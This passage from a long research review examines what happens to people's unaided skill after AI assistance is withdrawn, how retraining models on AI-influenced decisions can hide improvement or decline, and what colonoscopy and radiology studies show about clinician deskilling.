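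People who had the model's help made the better choice 71.7% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who worked alone. In the second half, after the model was removed, the first group fell to 61.9% and the second rose to 65.1%. The people who worked alone throughout had improved from 56% in their first five decisions to 66% in the first five of the second half. Those who had used the model scored 61% in their first five decisions without it, so they had probably learned something about the experts, but less than they would have learned by practising alone. The gap between the groups narrowed to about one point by the end.

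By chance, the model's first prediction was wrong for 12% of the people who used it. These people overruled later predictions more often than the others did and made better choices after the model was removed, 65% compared with 61%. The evidence is weak because the group had only about 18 people and the difference could be chance. Still, it is consistent with the effect of the warnings. In most of the tissue experiments, by contrast, the researchers showed people several correct recommendations before any wrong ones, which probably made the assistant more persuasive.

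Each participant gave many answers, but both Bauer and colleagues and Vicente and colleagues tested group differences as if every answer were independent. The small differences they reported, including the medical students' improvement and the three-point deficit after the model was removed, are therefore less certain than the published significance levels imply.

### Lost practice and lost effort

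The investment experiment shows that people can do poorly in a withdrawal test without having learned a wrong rule. The model was usually right, and the researchers had not planted a distinctive error that people could reproduce, but people lacked practice afterwards.

People who lose a machine's help may also stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants a chatbot that had the correct answers to 12 fraction problems, then removed it for three more. They solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had never had the chatbot solved 74% and skipped 11%. Skipping carried no penalty, so the researchers treated it as a measure of giving up.

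However, much of that difference in solved problems may have come from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers. In all, they excluded 43 of 163 people without the chatbot and only six of 191 with it. In a second experiment, they instead used an unaided pre-test to select participants. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked solutions and later removed it, so that both groups saw a similar change on the screen. The difference in solved problems fell to six percentage points, 71% compared with 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer reliable.

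People who perform well with a machine's help may also show no measurable benefit once it is taken away. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who played a board game with an AI's help finished with an average of 27 of 64 discs, compared with 22 for people without help. In later rounds without the AI, they had no reliable advantage.

### Choosing the comparison and the timing

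*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* defines what a withdrawal test should measure, under the name "skilling effect":

Skilling effect = average outcome for people who had the machine until now − average outcome for people who never had it

Both groups work without the machine when they are compared. In Experiment 2 of the original tissue study, the effect on 40/60 samples was 13 additional percentage points of error (18% minus 5%). Comparing the same people before and after the machine is removed gives a different answer. In Bauer and colleagues' experiment, performance fell by almost ten points when the model was removed, but the people who had used it were only about three points worse than those who never had. Most of the drop came from losing a useful tool rather than from losing skill.

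The comparison group also has to be at the same stage of the task. Experiment 3 of the original tissue study had no such group in its second phase, because everyone had used the assistant by then. The nearest comparison is the other group's first phase, when participants had had less practice and less time to get tired.

The methods paper proposes randomly assigning people to start and stop using a machine at different times, while others use it throughout or never. This would show whether the lasting effect grows with exposure. The tissue, investment and fraction experiments removed the machine once, within a single session, and tested people immediately. The 2026 tissue experiments took about 14 minutes in total. Vicente and colleagues recommend a "washout period", a break between using the machine and taking the test. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) illustrates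 why the timing of the test matters. Over four weeks, people's accuracy immediately after using an AI fell by 7.7 percentage points per step, compared with 3.5 points in their baseline judgements. The researchers attribute part of the steeper fall to short-term dependence or tiredness.

The participants were mostly students and online volunteers, and even the medical students did a task that required no medical knowledge. An experienced doctor might resist a planted error more easily, or might have more skill to lose, so studies of clinicians' unaided work, such as colonoscopy, are also needed.

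A withdrawal test also does not measure what the machine learned. In the tissue experiments, the assistant could not learn because its recommendations were fixed in advance. Developers who retrain a machine still need to compare its saved versions.

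## Retraining a machine on decisions it helped to make

Comparing saved versions of a machine shows how it changed, but not whether it got better. Improvement is hard to judge when the training labels are decisions people made with the previous version's advice, because the machine is then learning partly from its own output. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) models a firm that retrains in this way and cannot see the correct answers.

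The model by Sühr and colleagues builds on performative prediction, a theory that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 to describe predictions that change the data used for later training. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default, charges a higher interest rate and thereby makes default more likely. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts, as when a hospital follows up with patients after a machine predicts they will be readmitted. In both examples, the prediction changes the outcome. Sühr and colleagues instead assume that the ground truth, such as a patient's true illness, stays fixed and that the machine changes only the answers people give.

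### A firm that cannot see the right answers

In each period of the model, the firm deploys a machine, experts make decisions with its recommendations, and the firm trains the next version to reproduce those decisions. The model assumes perfect learning, meaning the new version matches those decisions exactly.

Utility measures how close an answer is to the ground truth. It has a minimum and a maximum, and differences too small for the firm to care about do not change it. Researchers can calculate utility in an experiment, but the firm in the model cannot.

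The collaborative characteristic function takes the utility of a machine, u, and gives the average utility of the decisions people make with that machine's help:

Δ(u) = u + δ

Here δ is what people add to the machine's recommendations, and it is negative if people make them worse. Under perfect learning, the next machine has the same utility as this period's joint decisions. The resulting sequence, called the learning path, reaches a stable point when further retraining no longer changes utility. At a stable point, people on average neither improve the machine's answers nor make them worse.

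Sühr and colleagues prove that if people never do worse than the machine, whatever its quality, utility never falls from one version of the machine to the next and eventually reaches a stable point. They also prove that utility never rises, and eventually reaches a stable point, if people never do better than the machine. Gains or losses accumulate because each machine starts at the utility of the last joint decisions. They eventually stop because utility has limits and every change that counts has a minimum size.

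Neither proposition implies that the stable point is good. If people approve everything a mediocre machine recommends, δ is zero and the machine stays mediocre. In practice, people may also improve on the recommendations of some machines and worsen those of others.

### Improvement and decline look the same

Suppose that people always close 40% of the gap between the machine's utility and 0.9, so that Δ(u) = u + 0.4(0.9 − u). People then improve on machines whose utility is below 0.9 and make worse decisions than machines above it. The table follows two firms, one with a weak first machine and one with a strong first machine.

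| First machine | After one retraining | After two | After three | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.756 | 0.814 | 0.90 |
| 0.98 | 0.948 | 0.929 | 0.917 | 0.90 |

Every new machine in the table matches its training labels perfectly, so both firms measure zero error each time. Yet one firm's machines are improving and the other's are getting worse.

Counting how often people overrule the machine does not help either. If utility is the share of loan files decided correctly, the first firm's officers must overrule the machine on at least 16 of every 100 files in the first period, 10 in the second and 6 in the third. For the other firm, the minimums are about 3, 2 and 1. Agreement between officers and machine could grow from period to period at both firms.

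The firm can tell the two situations apart only by finding the correct answers for some of its files. Sühr and colleagues suggest asking outside experts to confirm diagnoses, or following up with patients to see whether the first diagnosis was right. Checking a random sample of about 500 files per period would usually be enough to detect the fall from 98% to 94.8% correct.

A function can also have several stable points, in which case the quality of the first machine determines which one retraining reaches. Suppose people close 40% of the gap between a machine's utility and 0.9 when that utility is above 0.7, and 40% of the gap to 0.5 when it is below 0.7. A machine that starts at 0.71 leads to 0.786 after one round and eventually to 0.9, while one that starts at 0.69 leads to 0.614 and eventually to 0.5.

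### Measuring how strongly labels follow the machine

The function in the table can also be written as 0.36 + 0.6u. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies updates of the same form, but for a machine's predictions instead of their utility. In Hardt's basic model, the average label for a case is a "stable signal", which does not depend on the machine, plus the machine's prediction multiplied by a number β. If β is 0.6, raising the prediction by ten points raises the average label by six.

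A firm can see its machine's predictions even when it cannot see their utility, so it can estimate β from three successive versions. Suppose a bank's officers would approve 70% of seasonal workers if they worked alone. With advice, their approval rate is 40% of that figure plus 60% of the machine's own rate. A first machine that approves 20% of seasonal workers then leads to a second that approves 40% and a third that approves 52%. Dividing the second change by the first gives β:

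β = (52 − 40) / (40 − 20) = 0.6

The part of the label that does not come from the machine is 40 − 0.6 × 20, or 28 points. Retraining will settle at 28 / (1 − 0.6), or 70%. This is the officers' unaided approval rate, which the bank has calculated without having them work alone.

This calculation could help identify where a rule came from, but it assumes that nothing else changes between versions. Hardt shows that the ratio no longer isolates β if the stable signal or β varies over time, and both could vary if the officers are learning from the machine. The stable signal may also be wrong. If the officers are wrong to refuse 30% of seasonal workers, retraining will settle on their mistake.

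Hardt's main result is that even a weak stable signal can prevail over a machine's strong influence. If display ranking accounts for 90% of whether people click on an item and the item's quality for 10%, retraining still eventually settles on quality. But each retraining removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes about 22 retrainings to remove 90% of the initial error. If β is 1 or more, there may be no stable point, and developers have to add a penalty for large predictions. With the penalty, the machine learns to rank cases by the stable signal, but its absolute predictions are inaccurate.

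How long this takes also depends on whether the firm keeps old data. Sühr and colleagues assume that the firm trains only on the latest period, but many firms keep everything. Hardt compares the two approaches for language models that receive equal amounts of new human text and machine-generated text in each round. If developers discard older data, the initial error halves every round, so removing 90% of it takes four rounds. If they keep older data, the error falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of rounds, and removing 90% of it takes on the order of 100 rounds.

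According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), a stable machine may not exist when predictions strongly influence the data, and in other cases one exists but is extremely hard to compute. Sühr and colleagues' propositions require only that utility stop changing. This is a weaker condition, because a machine with constant utility could still make its errors on different people after each retraining.

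### The knapsack experiment

To estimate a characteristic function, Sühr and colleagues needed a task that people find hard but for which a computer can find the best answer. They chose the knapsack problem, in which a person chooses from items that each have a weight and a value, trying to pack the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. They defined utility as the value of the person's selection divided by the best possible value.

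In total, 1,408 people in the United Kingdom completed the study. Each worked on ten 18-item problems, with up to three minutes for each. The researchers excluded 119 people who had reloaded the page or used the browser's back button. Some of the remaining 1,289 worked alone, and the others saw recommendations from one of six machines, whose average utility ranged from 72% to 92%.

Everyone received £2 if they averaged at least 70% of the best value. Among people who worked alone, the researchers varied the bonus for each percentage point above 70%, which was nothing, 2 pence, 10 pence or 20 pence. Average utility was between 88.6% and 90% in all four groups, with no reliable differences. The researchers did not vary the bonus for people who had a machine's help, so the experiment does not show whether a larger bonus would make people use advice more carefully.

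The groups with machines all received the 10-pence bonus and took a quiz to check that they understood it. A comparison group that took the same quiz but worked alone averaged 90.9% on the problems. People with the weakest machine averaged 89.4%, far better than the machine's 72% but slightly worse than the comparison group. The difference from the comparison group could be due to chance, although it was reliable once the researchers adjusted for the time people spent on each problem. People with the best machine averaged 92.6%, about half a point more than the machine, a difference that could also be due to chance.

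Sühr and colleagues therefore treat 92% as an approximate stable point. They estimate that a firm could start with any of the six machines and end up with one that does slightly better than people working alone.

People sometimes submitted a selection worth less than the recommended one, even though the screen showed the total value of both. As the machines improved, people followed them more often, but those who did not were also more likely to submit something worse. If everyone had submitted the better of the two selections, the stable point would have been higher. A firm could automatically submit the better one, but only in tasks where it can score an answer without knowing the ground truth.

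### What the 92% estimate assumes

The characteristic function never reached the point of no improvement within the range the researchers tested, so the true stable point could be above 92%. This weakens the estimate more than the half-point difference does. But a straight line through the results for the weakest and best machines reaches the point of no improvement at about 93%, which is hardly different from 92%.

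A more serious limitation is that the researchers never retrained a machine on participants' answers. They trained all six machines on optimal solutions, because training on human solutions would have required a new round of the experiment for each version. The estimated path from 72% to 92% therefore links results from separate groups, each of which used a different machine once. The researchers later trained models on participants' solutions, and the models' utility covered a wide range that included the utility of the six machines. However, two equally good machines can make different errors, and people may respond differently to those errors. A machine trained on people's answers might make the kinds of errors people find hardest to notice.

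The estimate also depends on each machine learning its training labels perfectly. If each new machine in the earlier table reached only 95% of the utility of its training labels, the machines would settle at about 0.80 instead of 0.90, and the joint decisions at about 0.84, because the loss recurs with every retraining. Average utility can hide a growing bias, as it would have in the faces experiment.

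The model also leaves out changes in people, since a machine of a given kind always leads to the same average decisions. The tissue experiments suggest that people do change. If they keep making a machine's errors after it is gone, they bring those errors to their work with the next version, and the characteristic function itself shifts.

Finally, participants could see the total value of their own selection, which probably explains why the weakest machine did so little harm. Machine quality rose by 20 points across the six groups, but the quality of joint decisions rose by only about three points. A doctor or loan officer has no such running score and might follow a bad machine more closely.

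### What a machine can learn about its users

In the knapsack model, only the machine learns. Bordt and von Luxburg (2020), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, let both the machine and the people learn and see how every decision turns out, and they show that learning can still be slow.

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the option chosen. In this version, the machine sees some facts about a case and makes a recommendation. The person sees the recommendation and perhaps other facts, then chooses an action. Both then see the action and its result, and both want the best result.

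Private information and opacity can both make it harder to retrain a machine on decisions it helped to make. Private information might be a family history that a patient has told a doctor but that is not in the computer. Opacity means that neither side has information about how the other chooses. Suppose a machine recommends treatment A, the doctor gives treatment B, and the patient recovers. If the machine had information about how the doctor would have responded to every other recommendation, it could use this recovery to evaluate every recommendation rule that would also have led to B. Without that information, it can evaluate only the rule it used.

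Bordt and von Luxburg measure the loss as regret, the total shortfall compared with the best pair of rules for the machine and the person. In the table, T is the number of cases, K the number of possible actions and R the number of possible recommendations. The machine has N₁ possible rules and the person has N₂, and c is a fixed constant.

| Situation | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| Shared information and mutual understanding | At most √(2TK ln(N₁N₂)) |
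| Private information or opacity, with a person who follows a fixed rule | At least c√(TN₁) |
| The person tells the machine which rule to use | At most √(2TKN₁ ln(N₁N₂)) |
| Which rule is better for one side never depends on the other's rule | At most √(8T max(K, R) ln(max(N₁, N₂))) |

The important difference is that N₁ appears inside a logarithm in the first bound but not in the second. If the person has a single rule and the number of machine rules rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the first bound increases by about 40%, while the second increases about 32-fold. In the worst case, then, the machine can do no better than try its rules one by one.

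Developers can avoid this by preparing a few candidate machines and testing which works best with people. Bordt and von Luxburg show that a similar strategy, in which the person chooses the machine's rule, is close to the best possible without further assumptions.

Learning is also efficient in the last row of the table, where each side can improve independently of the other. This holds when a fixed procedure assigns every case to either the person or the machine, or when one side does not learn at all. Many methods for combining people and machines assume that the person does not learn, which makes the mathematics easier but rules out association effects in the person. Bordt and von Luxburg conjecture that the common arrangement in which a person reviews a machine's yes-or-no recommendation is one of the hard cases if both sides learn.

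The bounds describe perfectly rational learners with unlimited memory, and real people cannot do better than such learners. However, the bounds are worst cases, and an actual hospital or bank may face an easier problem. They also assume that the machine can experiment freely, which would be unethical with many patients.

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) addresses a related difficulty in repeated interaction. It considers an AI that should preserve people's correct answers and supply the ones they miss. If a person and the AI interact only once, developers can calibrate the AI in advance on data about people's answers. Over several rounds, people change how they answer in response to the AI, so the earlier data no longer describe them.

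### What people can learn about their machine

The selective labels problem also limits what people can learn about a machine, since a doctor who sends a patient home without a biopsy may never find out whether the patient was ill. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, analyse how the beliefs of such a doctor change when the doctor starts out unsure whether the machine is better or worse than their own judgement and updates this belief only after a biopsy.

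In an invented example, the better type of machine detects 90% of ill patients and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy ones. The worse type detects 70% and raises a false alarm for 20%. The doctor's accuracy lies in between, so the doctor would follow the better machine but overrule the worse one. When a biopsy confirms an alarm, the odds that the machine is the better type rise by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Each false alarm halves those odds (0.1/0.2).

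Suppose the machine is the better type, the doctor currently trusts it, and 200 of 1,000 patients are ill. The doctor orders a biopsy whenever the machine raises an alarm, and finds 180 ill patients and 80 healthy ones. Each healthy patient halves the doctor's trust, and these 80 halvings outweigh the 180 smaller increases from the ill patients, so the doctor loses trust in the machine. The doctor then returns to their own judgement and orders biopsies for some patients whom the machine had cleared. These biopsies show that the machine was often right, so trust recovers and the cycle starts again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when the condition is rare enough, a doctor with a better machine will waver like this forever.

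Now suppose the machine is the worse type and 500 of 1,000 patients are ill. A doctor who trusts it will confirm 350 alarms and find 100 false ones, and this time the confirmed alarms raise the doctor's confidence in the machine more than the false ones lower it. The machine also misses 150 ill patients, but the doctor sends them home and never learns of the mistake. The doctor may therefore become permanently convinced that the worse machine is better. With these accuracy figures, a doctor wavers endlessly about a better machine when fewer than about 23% of patients are ill, and may permanently trust a worse one when more than about 44% are.

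The doctor's situation can lead to frequent overruling even without the dislike of machines that is commonly used to explain it, according to a summary by ESMT Berlin, the business school where de Véricourt and Gurkan work. The researchers derived this result mathematically and did not test it on real doctors. It also depends on the doctor learning nothing from patients who had no biopsy. Following up a random sample of those patients would reveal the machine's misses.

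A machine that learns from the doctor's records has the same gap in its data. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining only on accepted cases, such as approved loans, can fail to converge to a stable machine.

### Tests with actual retraining

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) did retrain their models in an earlier simulation, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. They used hospital records to train networks to predict whether a patient would die within 48 hours, then updated the networks each year on data up to 2019 and tested them on the following year's patients.

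Before each update, the researchers altered the labels to imitate the effect of a false alarm. If the network wrongly predicted that a patient would die, the new label recorded a death, as if doctors had believed the prediction and stopped treatment. Most of the simulations did this for every false alarm, a worst case in which nobody questions the machine.

The networks got worse over the years and could end up predicting their own past outputs. But when measured against the altered labels, such a network can appear stable or even improve, as the firm's machines did in Sühr and colleagues' model. Hospitals often test a machine by running it without showing clinicians its predictions, but this test cannot reveal the problem because hidden predictions do not affect anyone's treatment.

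The researchers also simulated staff who caught some of the errors. When staff corrected half the false alarms from a network with a 20% false-alarm rate, the network deteriorated considerably less than one with a 10% rate and no corrections. Both networks added about the same number of false labels to the first update, but lowering the false-alarm rate removed only borderline errors, while the staff corrected errors of every kind. Real staff may offer less protection, because the people in the tissue experiments often missed the same kind of error, whereas the simulated staff corrected errors at random.

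Adam and colleagues left out cases where a correct warning helps save a patient and then looks like a false alarm in the data. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) addresses this problem, in which a new risk score becomes inaccurate because doctors were already intervening in response to the old one. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) examines the retraining of a model already in clinical use and suggests removing outcomes that the model may have influenced.

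Developers can teach a machine to recognise its own influence on data instead of removing the data it influenced. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests this with language models in a loop where simulated people repeat an AI's reports back to it without adding evidence. Models that had learned to discount repeated reports drifted less, and their errors were 65% to 91% lower across three measures. The models were not retrained between rounds, so the test covers a model's beliefs during an exchange, not what later versions would learn from it.

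## Colonoscopy before and after the arrival of AI

Studies of colonoscopy follow experienced doctors over several months, far longer than the tissue experiments lasted. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist inspects a patient's large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera passes them.

The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that after four Polish clinics introduced AI, their doctors' detection rate fell in colonoscopies performed without it.

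### The Polish comparison

The clinics introduced the AI in November and December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the doctor had the AI's help. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the period of about three months before the introduction with those from AI-off days in the three months after it. They left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the system.

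The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. After it arrived, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4%. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

The comparison uses only procedures without AI because the AI's help would otherwise hide a change in the doctors. On days when the AI was on, the detection rate was 25.3%, about three points below the rate before its introduction. If the patients were comparable, the doctors' own performance fell by six points and the AI's help added back three, though that gain could be due to chance. When the AI was off, the screen showed no marks to follow, so compliance cannot explain the decline. Each day without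 the AI was in effect a withdrawal test, except that the doctors knew the AI would return.

A trial that randomised only procedures would have missed the decline, because AI would have appeared to help when the 25.3% with AI was compared with the 22.4% without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way. A meta-analysis of 20 such trials found a benefit of 8.1 percentage points. The suggestion applies only to trials in which the doctors who did the unaided procedures also used AI regularly.

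### What else changed that winter

The study had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI. The trial randomised AI-on and AI-off days after the introduction, but the before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the detection rate.

The mix of patients changed somewhat. The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas, but the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points for age alone to explain the result. That is implausible given the small change in median age. When the researchers adjusted for age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding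 an adenoma were 0.69 times those before AI was introduced (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), almost the same as the unadjusted 0.70.

A change in the reasons for referral is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the clinics had no recorded reason for 37% of patients. Detection fell in all five referral categories, including "unknown", so a shift of patients between categories cannot explain the whole decline. Patients within a category may still have differed between the two periods.

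The change in workload is a more serious problem. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The additional patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but they could not check whether doctors hurried because they had no data on inspection times.

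The detection rate on days when the AI was on gives some support to the explanation that different patients or a faster pace lowered detection. Either change would have lowered detection with and without AI, whereas doctors who had only come to depend on the AI should have done well when it was on. In a separate randomised trial, the same AI system raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, which would have taken the Polish clinics from 28.4% before AI to about 34%. They reached only 25.3% with the AI on. But doctors who had become less attentive in general could also have done worse both with and without AI, and the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance.

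The automatic switching largely rules out another explanation, that doctors reserved the AI for certain patients and left an unusual group for unaided procedures. But staff who knew the schedule could still have booked some patients on AI days.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* raises seasonal variation as another possible explanation. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the short study period limits the effect of time and that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. This argument weakens the case for a natural drift in skill, but also the case that the doctors lost skill because of the AI.

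The small number of doctors also limits the result. The detection rate of the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate of the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, 26 of them the women's patients. With so few doctors, the study cannot show whether sex mattered or whether a few individuals happened to change. The statistical analysis allowed detection rates to differ between doctors but assumed that AI affected all doctors in the same way, so the confidence interval probably understates the uncertainty about how AI would affect other doctors.

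The clinics differed just as much:

| Clinic | Before AI | AI-off days afterwards | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean. A clinic whose rate is high partly by luck will tend to have a lower one next time, even if nothing changes. This can explain why Clinic 3's rate fell further than Clinic 2's, but it is a poor explanation for the fall in all four clinics together, because the researchers did not select them for having high rates.

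### Disuse, inattention and the machine's own misses

If the doctors did change, they may have lost a skill through disuse, paid less attention, or learned to overlook the same growths as the machine. Each of these problems would need a different remedy.

Disuse is the least likely explanation over such a short period. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study of accountants who lost an automated system they had used for more than a decade and found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The Polish doctors used AI for about three months and still did nearly half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without it. They did 648 unaided procedures, only about a fifth fewer than the 795 in the earlier period.

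Budzyń and colleagues favour reduced attention as the explanation, suggesting that doctors who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was on, and one by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Neither experiment shows that the inattention continues on days when doctors know they have no AI.

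Doctors might also be redirecting their attention. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, call this "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who relies on the AI to spot growths may put less effort into watching each frame and more into exposing the whole bowel wall. The detection rate without AI could then fall while other parts of the doctor's work improve.

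The remaining possibility is that endoscopists learn to miss what the AI misses, much as people in the tissue experiments went on making the machine's particular error after it was gone. An endoscopist who has seen the AI ignore a certain type of flat growth hundreds of times may stop regarding it as suspicious. Clinicians do follow a machine's misses while it is on. In an experiment by Yan Chen's team, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points when the AI missed a cancer, and they also looked less at the images. The AI missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 test mammograms, according to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. But this is evidence of compliance, and to show that readers had learned the machine's misses, the researchers would have to find them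 overlooking the same kinds of cancer later, without the AI.

Researchers could distinguish these changes by looking at which growths doctors miss. They could record colonoscopies done without AI, have a second endoscopist examine the same patients to find what the first one missed, and then run the AI on the recordings. A doctor who has come to wait for the AI's marks should miss more of the growths that the AI would have marked, while one who has learned from the AI to ignore certain growths should miss more of those it fails to mark. Since some growths are hard for anyone to see, the researchers would need to compare these misses with those the same doctor made before using AI, or with those of doctors who never used it.

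Disuse and general inattention could both make doctors miss whatever is hard to see, so the pattern of misses would not reliably distinguish them. To tell them apart, researchers could show the doctors recordings with known growths and pay them for each one they find. Inattentive doctors should improve as soon as they have a reason to concentrate, while doctors who have lost a skill would need practice.

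The Polish data contain only the growths that doctors found, so they give just a few hints about what doctors missed. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after AI was introduced as before (0.063 and 0.062), which suggests that any additional misses were mostly of less advanced growths. Patients with at least one detected adenoma had an average of about 1.9 in both periods. That would make sense if fewer of the later patients had adenomas at all, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out additional misses.

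In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov pointed out that the detection rate also left out sessile serrated lesions, which look different from ordinary adenomas and take more effort to detect. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that any loss of skill could be larger for these lesions and described their study as "hypothesis-generating".

### Later studies of unaided work

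A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in polyp detection after endoscopists stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp, whether an adenoma or another growth, of 5 millimetres or more.

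Among the six experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. None of these differences was reliable. Among the seven less experienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between the endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same after the AI was removed as before it was introduced.

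Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A temporary effect would fit reduced attention better than a lost skill.

The two results also conflict less than they appear to. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so it overlaps with the Polish interval. These doctors had gained nothing measurable from the AI and may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could miss a decline limited to those. For the less experienced doctors, procedures in the final phase took place on average 17 months after those in the first, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss. Three of these seven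 doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) reported an improvement at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The study analysed 4,712 matched colonoscopies over three years, and *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, while the others showed no significant change. The study was not randomised, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

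An overall detection rate does not show which growths doctors find. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) re-examines the Japanese data and notes that doctors found larger adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter attributes this to AI distracting doctors with trivial growths. However, doctors rarely overlook an invasive cancer, so the rooms without AI may instead have received sicker patients despite the matching. In either case, the data compare working with and without AI, and do not show whether anyone's unaided skill changed.

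*Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) avoided comparing different patients by having three radiologists reread 980 chest scans they had first read before ever using AI for such scans. They reread the scans after about 26 months of routine AI use, and again after three more months without it. The radiologists reported at least one nodule, a small spot on the lung, in 37.8% of scans originally, 26.5% in the first rereading and 43.2% in the second. Most of the difference involved nodules of 5 millimetres or less.

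| Doctors | What they had to find | Before AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 endoscopists, Poland | An adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4%, with AI still in use on other days |
| 6 experienced endoscopists, Norway | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 27.2%, after removal |
| 7 less experienced endoscopists, Norway | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 36.3%, after removal |
| 3 radiologists | A lung nodule | 37.8% | 26.5% at first, 43.2% after three months |

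The radiologists' recovery supports a temporary effect, but the study had no independent record of which scans contained nodules. The radiologists may have missed real nodules in the first rereading, reported false ones in the second, or both. The original readings were part of ordinary clinical work and the later ones were for research, which could explain some of the first drop. By the last reading, the radiologists had also seen every scan twice before.

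None of these studies compared doctors who used AI with similar doctors who never had it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI for set periods in random order. Clinics could also introduce AI on randomly chosen dates, so that researchers could measure how much detection changes without AI at the clinics still waiting for it. In the meantime, van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals monitor performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off.

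## Patrol forecasts and hospital alarms

The colonoscopy studies measured how working with a machine affected doctors. A machine's advice can also determine where people look and whom they treat. Even if every entry in the resulting records is true, retraining the machine on them can count the effects of its earlier advice as independent evidence.

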